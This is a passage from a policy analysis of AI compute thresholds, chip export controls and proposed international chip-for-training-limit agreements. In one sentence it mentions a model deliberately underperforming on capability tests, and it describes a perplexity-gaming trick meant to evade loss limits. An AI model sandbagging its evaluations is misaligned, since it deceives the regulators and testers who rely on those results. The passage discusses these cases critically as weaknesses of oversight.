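Lowering the general threshold to 10^25 operations has already met opposition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October 2026 that a draft bill with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

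McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, at least for Anthropic, because some of the company's frontier models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The worry about startups is better founded. A run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall. But Congress could exempt small companies from the more expensive duties without exempting Anthropic's best models.

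### Capability tests and loss limits

Tests measure danger more directly than compute does. Heim and Koessler listed several problems with testing in 2024: testers can't prove that an ability is absent, companies can choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. They also doubted that regulators had the necessary expertise. Of these objections, the one about expertise has held up least well. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the British and American testers published their assessment a week later. The assessment was preliminary, and its overall hacking score was based on a single benchmark, but the public learned more about K3's danger from it than they could have from the model's training compute.

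A test still comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run, and a government has to know about a model before it can test it. Governments therefore also need some way to identify which training runs matter before they start. Tests are less useful for denying rivals military AI, because a laboratory in Beijing has no reason to hand its best military model to American testers.

Loss might be a better filter than compute, because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A commenter from the testing organization METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it "directionally much better than just compute" because it accounts for better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring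 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. That is a large omission, given how much reinforcement learning contributed to R1.

A company could also cheat by making its model's perplexity misleadingly high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score, even though it could still write excellent malware. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

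They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole its methods, capabilities could jump. They still support a loss limit as a start, but would like to restrict research on algorithms too. That restriction would be very hard to enforce because an algorithm can fit on a page.

### Regulating the developer or all of its chips

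A law can also cover models based on who develops them. If a developer spends billions of dollars on AI, the law could cover all its powerful models, including those that took fewer than 10^26 operations. This would close the gap that McCandlish revealed and answer most of Sacks's complaint. The FRONTIER Act already uses spending and revenue to decide which developers have more obligations, but it also keeps the compute threshold. A revenue test would miss dangerous models from developers with little revenue. The Arc Institute, for example, is a nonprofit that gives its models away, so the test would miss Evo 2 and any more dangerous successor.

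*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting all of a company's computing. The company would log what every chip is doing, and auditors would check how much of the total goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a limit cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and most of the remaining computing serves customers. Failed experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data would all count toward the limit, so a company would gain nothing by splitting a project into small runs.

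A limit set as a share of a company's chips gets looser as the company grows. If its total grows to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing at a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the error is equivalent to 60,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips could finish a hidden run of 10^26 operations in 49 days.

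An absolute limit on capacity, such as the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule, is better for denying a rival computing power than any limit on training runs, because it also restricts inference and does not loosen as the rival buys more chips elsewhere. But like the 10^26 threshold, it misses smaller models that could be dangerous. The chips it allows without a license could train a model the size of Evo 2 in about 12 weeks, with no requirement that anyone test the result.

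## Proposals to exchange chip access for limits on training

The US government has traded chips for security promises and for investment in American data centers. Some researchers have instead proposed giving countries advanced chips if they accept common rules on training, and cutting off access for countries that refuse. Governments would still sort countries into groups, but by what each had agreed to do, and the same training rules would apply to every country that joined.

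Four proposals describe in detail how to exchange chip access for limits on training. Two would start with the United States and its allies, and the other two would need China to take part from the start.

### Starting with American allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the present system of nuclear inspections. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments. The proposal sets no limit on the number of operations in a training run. Members would instead test frontier models for dangerous abilities before deployment, and each country's own laws would govern models without such abilities.

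Countries that gain most from AI would owe the others compensation, such as subsidized access to models, computing power for running them, or cash. Nonmembers could lose access to chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the same restrictions.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would write safety standards and certify that countries follow them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country without certified regulation. National regulators would look more closely at training runs above 10^26 operations. Developers would have to notify the regulator before starting such a run, and might eventually need its approval, but these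 runs would remain legal.

O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. Belfield expected the agency to begin without China because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger over the chip controls and American fears of espionage. China would therefore be excluded at first, but could get chips later by meeting the standards. Belfield argued that this was friendlier than the existing controls, which gave China no way to regain access. That was a fair point in 2024, but since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case without asking China to regulate training, so certification would now be worth less to Beijing.

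### Starting with China

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty to stop that. A version with the same basic framework appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

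The draft sets these limits. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization at 16 bits:

| Training operations | Rule | Approximate cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Above $1.4 million |
| Above 10^23, as further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned | Above $140,000 |

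DeepSeek V3 and Evo 2 would both have exceeded the limit for a new model, though the draft lets officials exempt activities they consider safe, such as medical technology.

Scher and colleagues would require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s to move to a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, about 2% of what a Chinese company can now rent abroad without a license. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. They also wanted to exempt hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips.

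Members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while sales to nonmembers would carry a presumption of denial. Nonmembers could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get than chips, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto.

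The AI Futures Project released the fourth proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries first declare their computing power, then pause all new training while they negotiate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, companies then train new models from the early 2030s in monitored data centers, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. The companies pause again in the mid-2030s, when models are about as able as the best human experts.

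Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement would survive that long. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason not to wait decades. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country training in secret on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

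The four proposals compare as follows:

| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Most countries that accept the terms; China undecided | Countries with certified regulation; probably US allies first | Every country; the US and China are founders | The US and China, then others |
| What members must do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, withhold chips from nonmembers | Meet safety standards, track chips, withhold them from uncertified countries | Move chips to monitored sites, ban some AI research | Move chips to audited sites, make companies publish their methods |
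| Training limit | Safety standards based on dangerous abilities | Closer scrutiny above 10^26 operations | Ban above 10^24, approval above 10^22 | A capability ceiling that rises over time |
| What outsiders lose | Chips, cloud computing, dangerous weights | Large quantities of the best chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with possible sanctions or attack | Licensed chips and a share of the gains |
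| How members check compliance | Expert inspections, reviews by other members, intelligence | Chip register, audits, features built into chips | Resident inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers | Auditors and monitoring equipment in data centers |

### Checking where a chip is and what it is doing

Inspectors need to know where chips are to enforce country-based access rules, and they also need to know what the chips are doing to enforce limits on training.

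To check a chip's location, Belfield favors timing a signal to the chip and back, the method BIS once suggested for authorized data centers. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would respond "a few microseconds" late, but the 7,800 kilometers between Frankfurt and Beijing would add at least 78 milliseconds to the round trip. The longer delay helps the proposal because ordinary network traffic could hide a few microseconds but not 78 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip respond late but not early, so the best way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device that stays in Frankfurt.

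Nvidia built optional software for checking a chip's location in late 2025. An owner who wants to avoid the check can leave the software off, and Scher and colleagues make the same objection to any check that depends on owners updating their chips. A location check also cannot show who is renting the chip, so it could enforce a ban on shipments to China but not a ban on renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

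Checking what the chips compute is harder. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centers and measure power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training methods in 2025 needed much more bandwidth than inference. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

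A reliable count of chips would help to check compliance with a training limit, especially if the limit is high. At 40% utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s takes 292 days to reach Belfield's limit of 10^26 operations, but less than three days to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24. Belfield's agency could therefore concentrate on a small number of very large sites, while Scher and colleagues' proposal would require checking workloads almost everywhere.

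| Check | Can it enforce a country rule? | Can it enforce a training limit? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with inspections | Yes | Only by limiting capacity | Possible now for large sites |
| Signal timing | Yes | No | Usable where owners cooperate |
| Slow connections between chips | No | Partly | Possible now, but new training methods could defeat it |
| Rerunning declared work | No | Yes | Still in development |
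| Chips that stop working without a renewed permit | Yes | Yes, if the permit depends on the work | Probably years away |

Estimates of how long the missing technology would take vary. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a government trying to cheat undetected, and another one or two years to retrofit existing chips. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring equipment for Plan A at one to two years. These estimates may not conflict, because auditors would install and guard Plan A's equipment in person, while the longer estimate is for monitoring chips remotely. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, which is small compared with what the industry spends on chips.

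These proposals would not cover AI outside data centers. A country could keep all its commitments on training and still put small models in its drones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

### Would a country join?

A hypothetical country wants 100,000 H100s. After paying for them, it would get $10 billion of value from uses the agreement allows, mostly inference, and could get another $5 billion from training the agreement forbids. Inspections would cost it $1 billion, including the value of any secrets it lost.

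If the country joins, it gains $9 billion. If it stays out, it can use any chips it finds however it likes, so it expects to gain $15 billion multiplied by its chance of finding them. It should join if:

**value of allowed uses − cost of inspections > chance of getting chips elsewhere × (value of allowed uses + value of forbidden training)**

With these numbers, joining is better as long as the chance of getting the chips elsewhere is below 60%. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how the offer can fail:

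| Situation | Gain from joining | Expected gain from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of getting chips elsewhere | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | Join |
| China starts exporting good chips, so the chance is 80% | $9 billion | $12 billion | Stay out |
| The chance is 30%, but the forbidden training is worth $30 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion | Stay out |
| The chance is 30%, and the country sees only a 50% chance that members will deliver | $4 billion | $4.5 billion | Stay out |
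| The country can already buy the chips freely | $9 billion | $15 billion | Stay out |

The last row describes most countries today. A company in India or Poland can buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, so an offer of chip access would add nothing. The members would first have to restrict that access, as the Diffusion Rule would have done if BIS had enforced it. Allies complained bitterly about that rule, although it set no general limit on training.

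O'Keefe's benefit-sharing gives countries more reason to join. Belfield's rules would restrict very little training in most countries, since few have a company that could afford a run of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues' ban above 10^24 would restrict training in far more countries, because many universities and startups can afford the $1.4 million needed to reach that threshold. The proposal partly makes up for this by making it dangerous to stay out. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence, including countries that never signed.

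The arithmetic also leaves out the benefit of a safer world. A small country would enjoy most of that benefit whether or not it joined, so the benefit has little effect on its choice. It matters much more to the United States and China, which already have chips and would join mainly to restrain each other.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept such a deal because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Washington is least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

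*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China feels it is losing. The essay puts the American lead in models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. One of Plan A's authors answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. That may be true, but both countries have to want one at the same time, which requires the leading country to fear AI more than it values its lead.

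### Chinese chips

All four proposals depend on controlling the supply of chips, and China is trying to build a supply of its own. Belfield acknowledges that excluding countries gives them a reason to produce their own chips, but answers that the export controls already give them that reason and that China is years or even decades from success. O'Keefe is less confident, and writes that if China succeeds, Chips for Peace "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

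Scher et al. and the AI Futures Project would put inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Every new Huawei chip would then go to a monitored site, which would control Chinese-made chips much better than Belfield's plan, but only if China agreed. Belfield's plan could begin without Chinese consent, though it would get weaker every year that Chinese factories improved.

### Cheating and leaving

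O'Keefe warns that a member could collect its share of chips and model weights and then quit. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues admit that preventing withdrawal is hard, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention the option of kill switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters.

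Plan A makes kill switches part of the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chips would eventually run cryptographic software that lets either government halt them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that either country could then cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because its own economy depended less on AI. Experts would also disagree about whether a training run was dangerous enough to justify using the switch, whereas governments can see missiles on radar.

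The essay's best point is that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In the scenario, the two countries' regulators disagree over a new training method, and their presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The Plan A author replied that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even this arrangement would improve on the present. The latter claim is plausible, but a capability ceiling needs constant interpretation, so such disputes would be routine.

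The inspection procedure that Scher and colleagues propose has a serious gap. A member can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. After a veto, rivals would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and the resident inspectors at declared sites, who would not help detect cheating elsewhere.

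### Small clusters and better algorithms

A developer could try to avoid monitoring by splitting a training run across many small sites. Astral Codex Ten replies that the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

This is more reassuring for Plan A, which concerns the frontier, than for a ban at 10^24 operations. If the frontier is between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, 0.1% of it is between 10^23 and 10^24, so decentralized training may already be close to the banned size. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach the limit in 18 days at 40% utilization, or 37 days if slow connections halved their efficiency. The draft treaty forbids connecting sites for this purpose, but Scher and colleagues think that groups of fewer than 100 chips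 may be quite difficult to locate.

The limits also miss some ways to improve a model that take little compute. If the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into a smaller model averaged 10,000 tokens, and it used each one twice, the training took about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a third of the level at which the treaty requires approval.

Better algorithms would make these problems worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 three years from now could do more than 16 can today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that reduces the computation needed to train general AI, and have inspectors interview researchers to check that they had stopped. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea.

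The AI Futures Project would also try to slow this research, but it would make companies publish what they find. A commenter on its announcement argued that publication could give everyone access to an extremely efficient algorithm. Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant raised a different problem with secrecy: if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. The disagreement is hard to resolve because it depends on whether such an algorithm exists. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring huge clusters, and says the case for the Secure Chips Agreement would be much weaker otherwise.

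### How much would governments see?

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. This might make the AI chip industry one of the most heavily regulated, but would hardly affect anyone else. It points out that the January 2026 rule for H200 exports already requires customer checks and laboratory tests.

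The comparison works for factories and chip sales, but less well for inference. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would give governments physical access to unencrypted data in the data centers that run AI models. If most of the economy came to depend on AI, officials could read a company's business plans or a politician's campaign strategy. Plan A would let some consumer services delete users' conversations immediately, but according to the essay, the strongest privacy guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. The cap for computing with no such guarantee would be 100 billion H100s, a million times as many.

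The Plan A author answered that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. If so, it is unclear why the caps are so lopsided. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies raced ahead in secret. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for their treaty, though they concede that a government could abuse it. Both replies compare the agreements with a bad alternative, and neither offers a way to stop a government from keeping the monitoring equipment and dropping the privacy rules.

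### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Most of them have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in return they can get civilian nuclear technology. Exporters may supply nuclear material to these countries only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect it. Belfield's proposal copies this structure closely, with chips in place of uranium and an AI agency in place of the nuclear one.

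Chips are easier to control than nuclear-related goods in one respect. Belfield notes that many steps in chipmaking depend on between one and three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods on the main international control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

But uranium is easier to inspect than chips. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons use about 90%, so an inspector can measure how close a sample is to weapons grade. An H100 answering medical questions is physically identical to one training a forbidden model. O'Keefe adds that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. Refusing to sell them therefore does more harm to a country outside the agreement, which makes the threat stronger but harder to justify to a country that wants chips for its hospitals.

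The NPT also divides its members into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and all the others, which may not. Belfield expects similar resentment of a chip agreement, especially from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but argues that existing controls are unequal too, and that this agreement would at least let countries earn access. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is fairer about training, because the same limits bind the United States and China. But it distributes power less fairly, since those two countries could amend it for everyone by agreeing between themselves, unless they let others onto the council.

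Nuclear inspectors also had time to learn, since the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and its standard inspection agreement followed only in the early 1970s. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, propose giving countries 120 days to find and move their chips.

The NPT has worked fairly well but not perfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left, and then tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so an AI treaty with the NPT's record would be a failure by their standard.

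India's case also shows why a policy of withholding chips might not last. In 2008, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use, although India had kept its weapons and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was a large market and a useful partner against China. Chip exporters would be similarly tempted to sell to any big country that refused limits on training for long enough.

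## Where denial and risk reduction need different settings

A government writing a compute rule has to decide how high to set the threshold, whom it binds, what happens after a violation and when the rule ends. The best choices depend on whether the government wants to hold back a rival or prevent a catastrophe:

| Parameter | Strategic denial | Risk reduction | Does one setting fit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
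| Threshold level | A low limit on the rival's total computing power | The smallest training run likely to produce a dangerous model, whoever trains it | No |
| Updating | Rises with the largest training runs | Falls as algorithms improve | No |
| Domestic developers | Exempt, except from rules against theft | Covered | Only on security |
| The rival | Cut off from chips | Bound by the same limits as everyone else | Only if the rival can earn chips by accepting limits |
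| Information | Secret | Warnings go to every developer | Partly |
| Response to a breach | Withhold chips and punish | Stop the run, find the cause, keep inspectors in place | Rarely |
| Ending the rule | When the rival stops being a threat or stops needing the chips | When there is good evidence that the models are safe | No |

### Who pays for a low threshold

A low denial threshold places very little burden on a government's own AI developers. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP applies only to companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia may lose sales, but no American laboratory has to train a smaller model. A low safety threshold, however, burdens domestic companies, which is why David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations. If lawmakers insist on one threshold for both purposes, domestic companies will push it up, probably to a level too high to serve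 either.

The two limits should also cover different activities. A denial limit works best if it covers all the rival's chips, including those used to run finished models (inference), while a safety rule can mostly exempt inference once a model has passed its tests.

A safety rule that exempted American companies would have missed 79% of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list of those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A denial rule has to exempt American companies, because slowing them down shrinks the American lead. But a domestic rule on securing model weights serves both aims.

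### Two thresholds that start at 10^26

A threshold meant for denial has to rise over time to stay useful. If the United States wants to keep China a fixed distance behind, it gains little by restricting training runs that were impressive three years ago. The Diffusion Rule reflected this logic by raising the limit for approved national operators eightfold between early 2025 and 2027.

A danger threshold has to fall, because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models.

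Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. Belfield cites a projection of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which implies growth of about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4. For algorithms, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Starting both thresholds at 10^26 gives:

**denial threshold = 10^26 × 4^years**

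**danger threshold = 10^26 ÷ 3^years**

| | Denial threshold | Danger threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| After one year | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 144 |

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run at the denial threshold would cost about $2.2 billion after two years, and a run at the danger threshold about $16 million. Finishing within 90 days would take 520,000 H100s for the larger run and 3,600 for the smaller one. Many startups could afford the smaller run, but only a handful of companies could afford the larger one.

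Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, but its range ran from five months to 14. Growth at the frontier may also have slowed, since Anthropic says that it trained some frontier models in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. The gap after two years changes as follows:

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | Yearly fall in compute needed | Ratio after two years |
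|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 5.3-fold (halving every five months) | 449 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 144 |
| 4-fold | 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 52 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 36 |
| None | 3-fold | 9 |

Even if the largest runs stopped growing, the thresholds would differ by a factor of nine. The Anthropic figures offer a rough check on the algorithmic rate. If one of those models beats Grok-3 with less than a quarter of the compute, the compute needed for that performance fell at least twofold a year. This compares two companies, though, and Anthropic may already have been more efficient in 2025.

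Which way the two lines move also depends on assumptions. A government might want to deny China one particular capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, instead of keeping it a year behind. That denial threshold would fall as algorithms improve, as the danger threshold does. But the danger threshold could rise if defenses improved, for example if software companies fixed most of the flaws that a model of a given ability could find.

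A safety regulator may also raise its threshold for practical reasons. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it exempts models as dangerous as those that justified the rule. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act is a safety bill, but officials could only raise its threshold, which is a rule better suited to denial.

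One law can still set separate thresholds for denial and risk reduction. But if officials update a single threshold for both purposes, they will have to give up one of them.

### Treatment of the rival, breaches and endings

China remains a source of AI risk even when other countries deny it chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems, so a safety regime without China leaves out one of the two countries most able to cause an accident. Chinese developers would reduce the risk by testing their models well, even if American researchers had to teach them how.

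That help could conflict with denial, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and OpenAI then used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. An official focused on denial would have had a reason to keep the method from China. The same official would also want to keep many warnings about American models secret, for the same reasons that training reports are hard to share.

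After a breach, denial means cutting off supplies, while risk reduction means stopping the dangerous run and learning what went wrong, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. North Korea shows how the first response can undermine the second. In November 2002, the United States and its partners suspended fuel-oil shipments over a suspected uranium enrichment program. North Korea expelled the international nuclear inspectors the next month. It might have done so anyway, but inspectors could no longer monitor its main reactor site. A data center operator cut off from new chips could likewise turn away inspectors while keeping the chips it already has.

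Developers can help end a safety rule by helping to produce good evidence that the models it covers are safe, but a denial rule usually ends for reasons that no Chinese laboratory can influence. COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, operated from 1949 until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, a denial rule that would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would be eight times bigger after 18 months. A time limit makes sense for denial, since the chips will eventually be out of date, but it gives China no reason to test its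 models in the meantime.

### The case for a single regime

O'Keefe makes the best argument for combining the two aims. Countries may loosen their safety laws to attract AI companies and investment, and a country with strict laws then loses business without making the world much safer. If every country with weak safety laws loses access to advanced chips, developers have little reason to move to one. O'Keefe says that the ability to exclude countries from chips "undergirds the whole agreement". Belfield would apply the same idea within a country, so that a company that refuses oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run.

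This works only if a country can gain access to chips by adopting the safety rules and lose it by abandoning them. American controls do not currently work this way. A Chinese laboratory cannot get Blackwell chips by testing its models, and a laboratory in an allied country does not lose its chips by failing to test. O'Keefe's argument supports a regime that nobody has tried and offers little support for the current controls.

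A lead over China might also give American companies time to be cautious. Chips are central to this argument because governments can withhold them. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic partly credits export controls for the democracies' lead in computing power in an essay on two scenarios for 2028.

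An earlier critique of Plan A estimated that American companies are eight months ahead of China. If so, and if both countries advance at the same speed, American companies could stop for eight months before China caught up. If chip controls halved China's speed, American companies could stop for 16 months, or work at half speed indefinitely and keep the same lead. So controls that slow China give American companies more time than a one-off head start does.

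But an American company cannot use the lead over China to pause on its own. If Anthropic stopped for eight months, it would fall behind OpenAI and Google long before it fell behind China. The United States would need a domestic rule that slowed them all together. The argument that a lead gives time to pause therefore supports chip controls only if they are combined with domestic limits.

### What Amodei proposed

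Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a package. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of AI progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for a law. Its summary of the earlier plan included both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

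The November proposals have these main terms:

| | For American developers | For China |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk | Stricter export controls |
| What triggers it | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards | The buyer's country and the class of chip |
| Timing | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | No end date tied to safety |
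| Oversight | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Talks on AI safety |

Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress to pass three chip bills through the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. All three moved closer to passage on December 3, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico).

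Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that Amodei had considered limiting the compute that American companies spend on improving capabilities, but now prefers to block models that become too capable for their safeguards. Parekh calls the result close to a license to train. Amodei is therefore advocating two rules rather than a single compute regime, since the rule for China covers chips and the domestic one covers capabilities, with no training-compute threshold. Officials could update each rule separately.

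The timing is harder to reconcile. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The same essay expressed hope for "even an extra year or two" to make AI safer. If the lead is about eight months, even one extra year is too long unless export controls slow China considerably or China agrees to slow down too. Amodei's plan includes both, but nobody has shown that the controls slow China enough, and China has not agreed to slow down.

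A more modest delay might fit within an eight-month lead. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model and has wide uncertainty. It assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

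Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, more than any plausible American lead could cover. Lifland would pause AI research at home as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate, trying to slow China only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Amodei would keep the export controls in place during talks. Their disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. A lead may be enough if the research takes six months, but if it takes ten years, the United States needs an agreement with China, and the effect of chip controls on Beijing's willingness to sign matters more than the months they add to the American lead.

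Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these proposals, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers. But the domestic limits would apply to Anthropic too, and it has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

### How Beijing has responded

Chinese officials have often objected to chip controls and called for AI safety at the same time. On October 18, 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip thresholds, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, the Chinese side protested against American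 restrictions.

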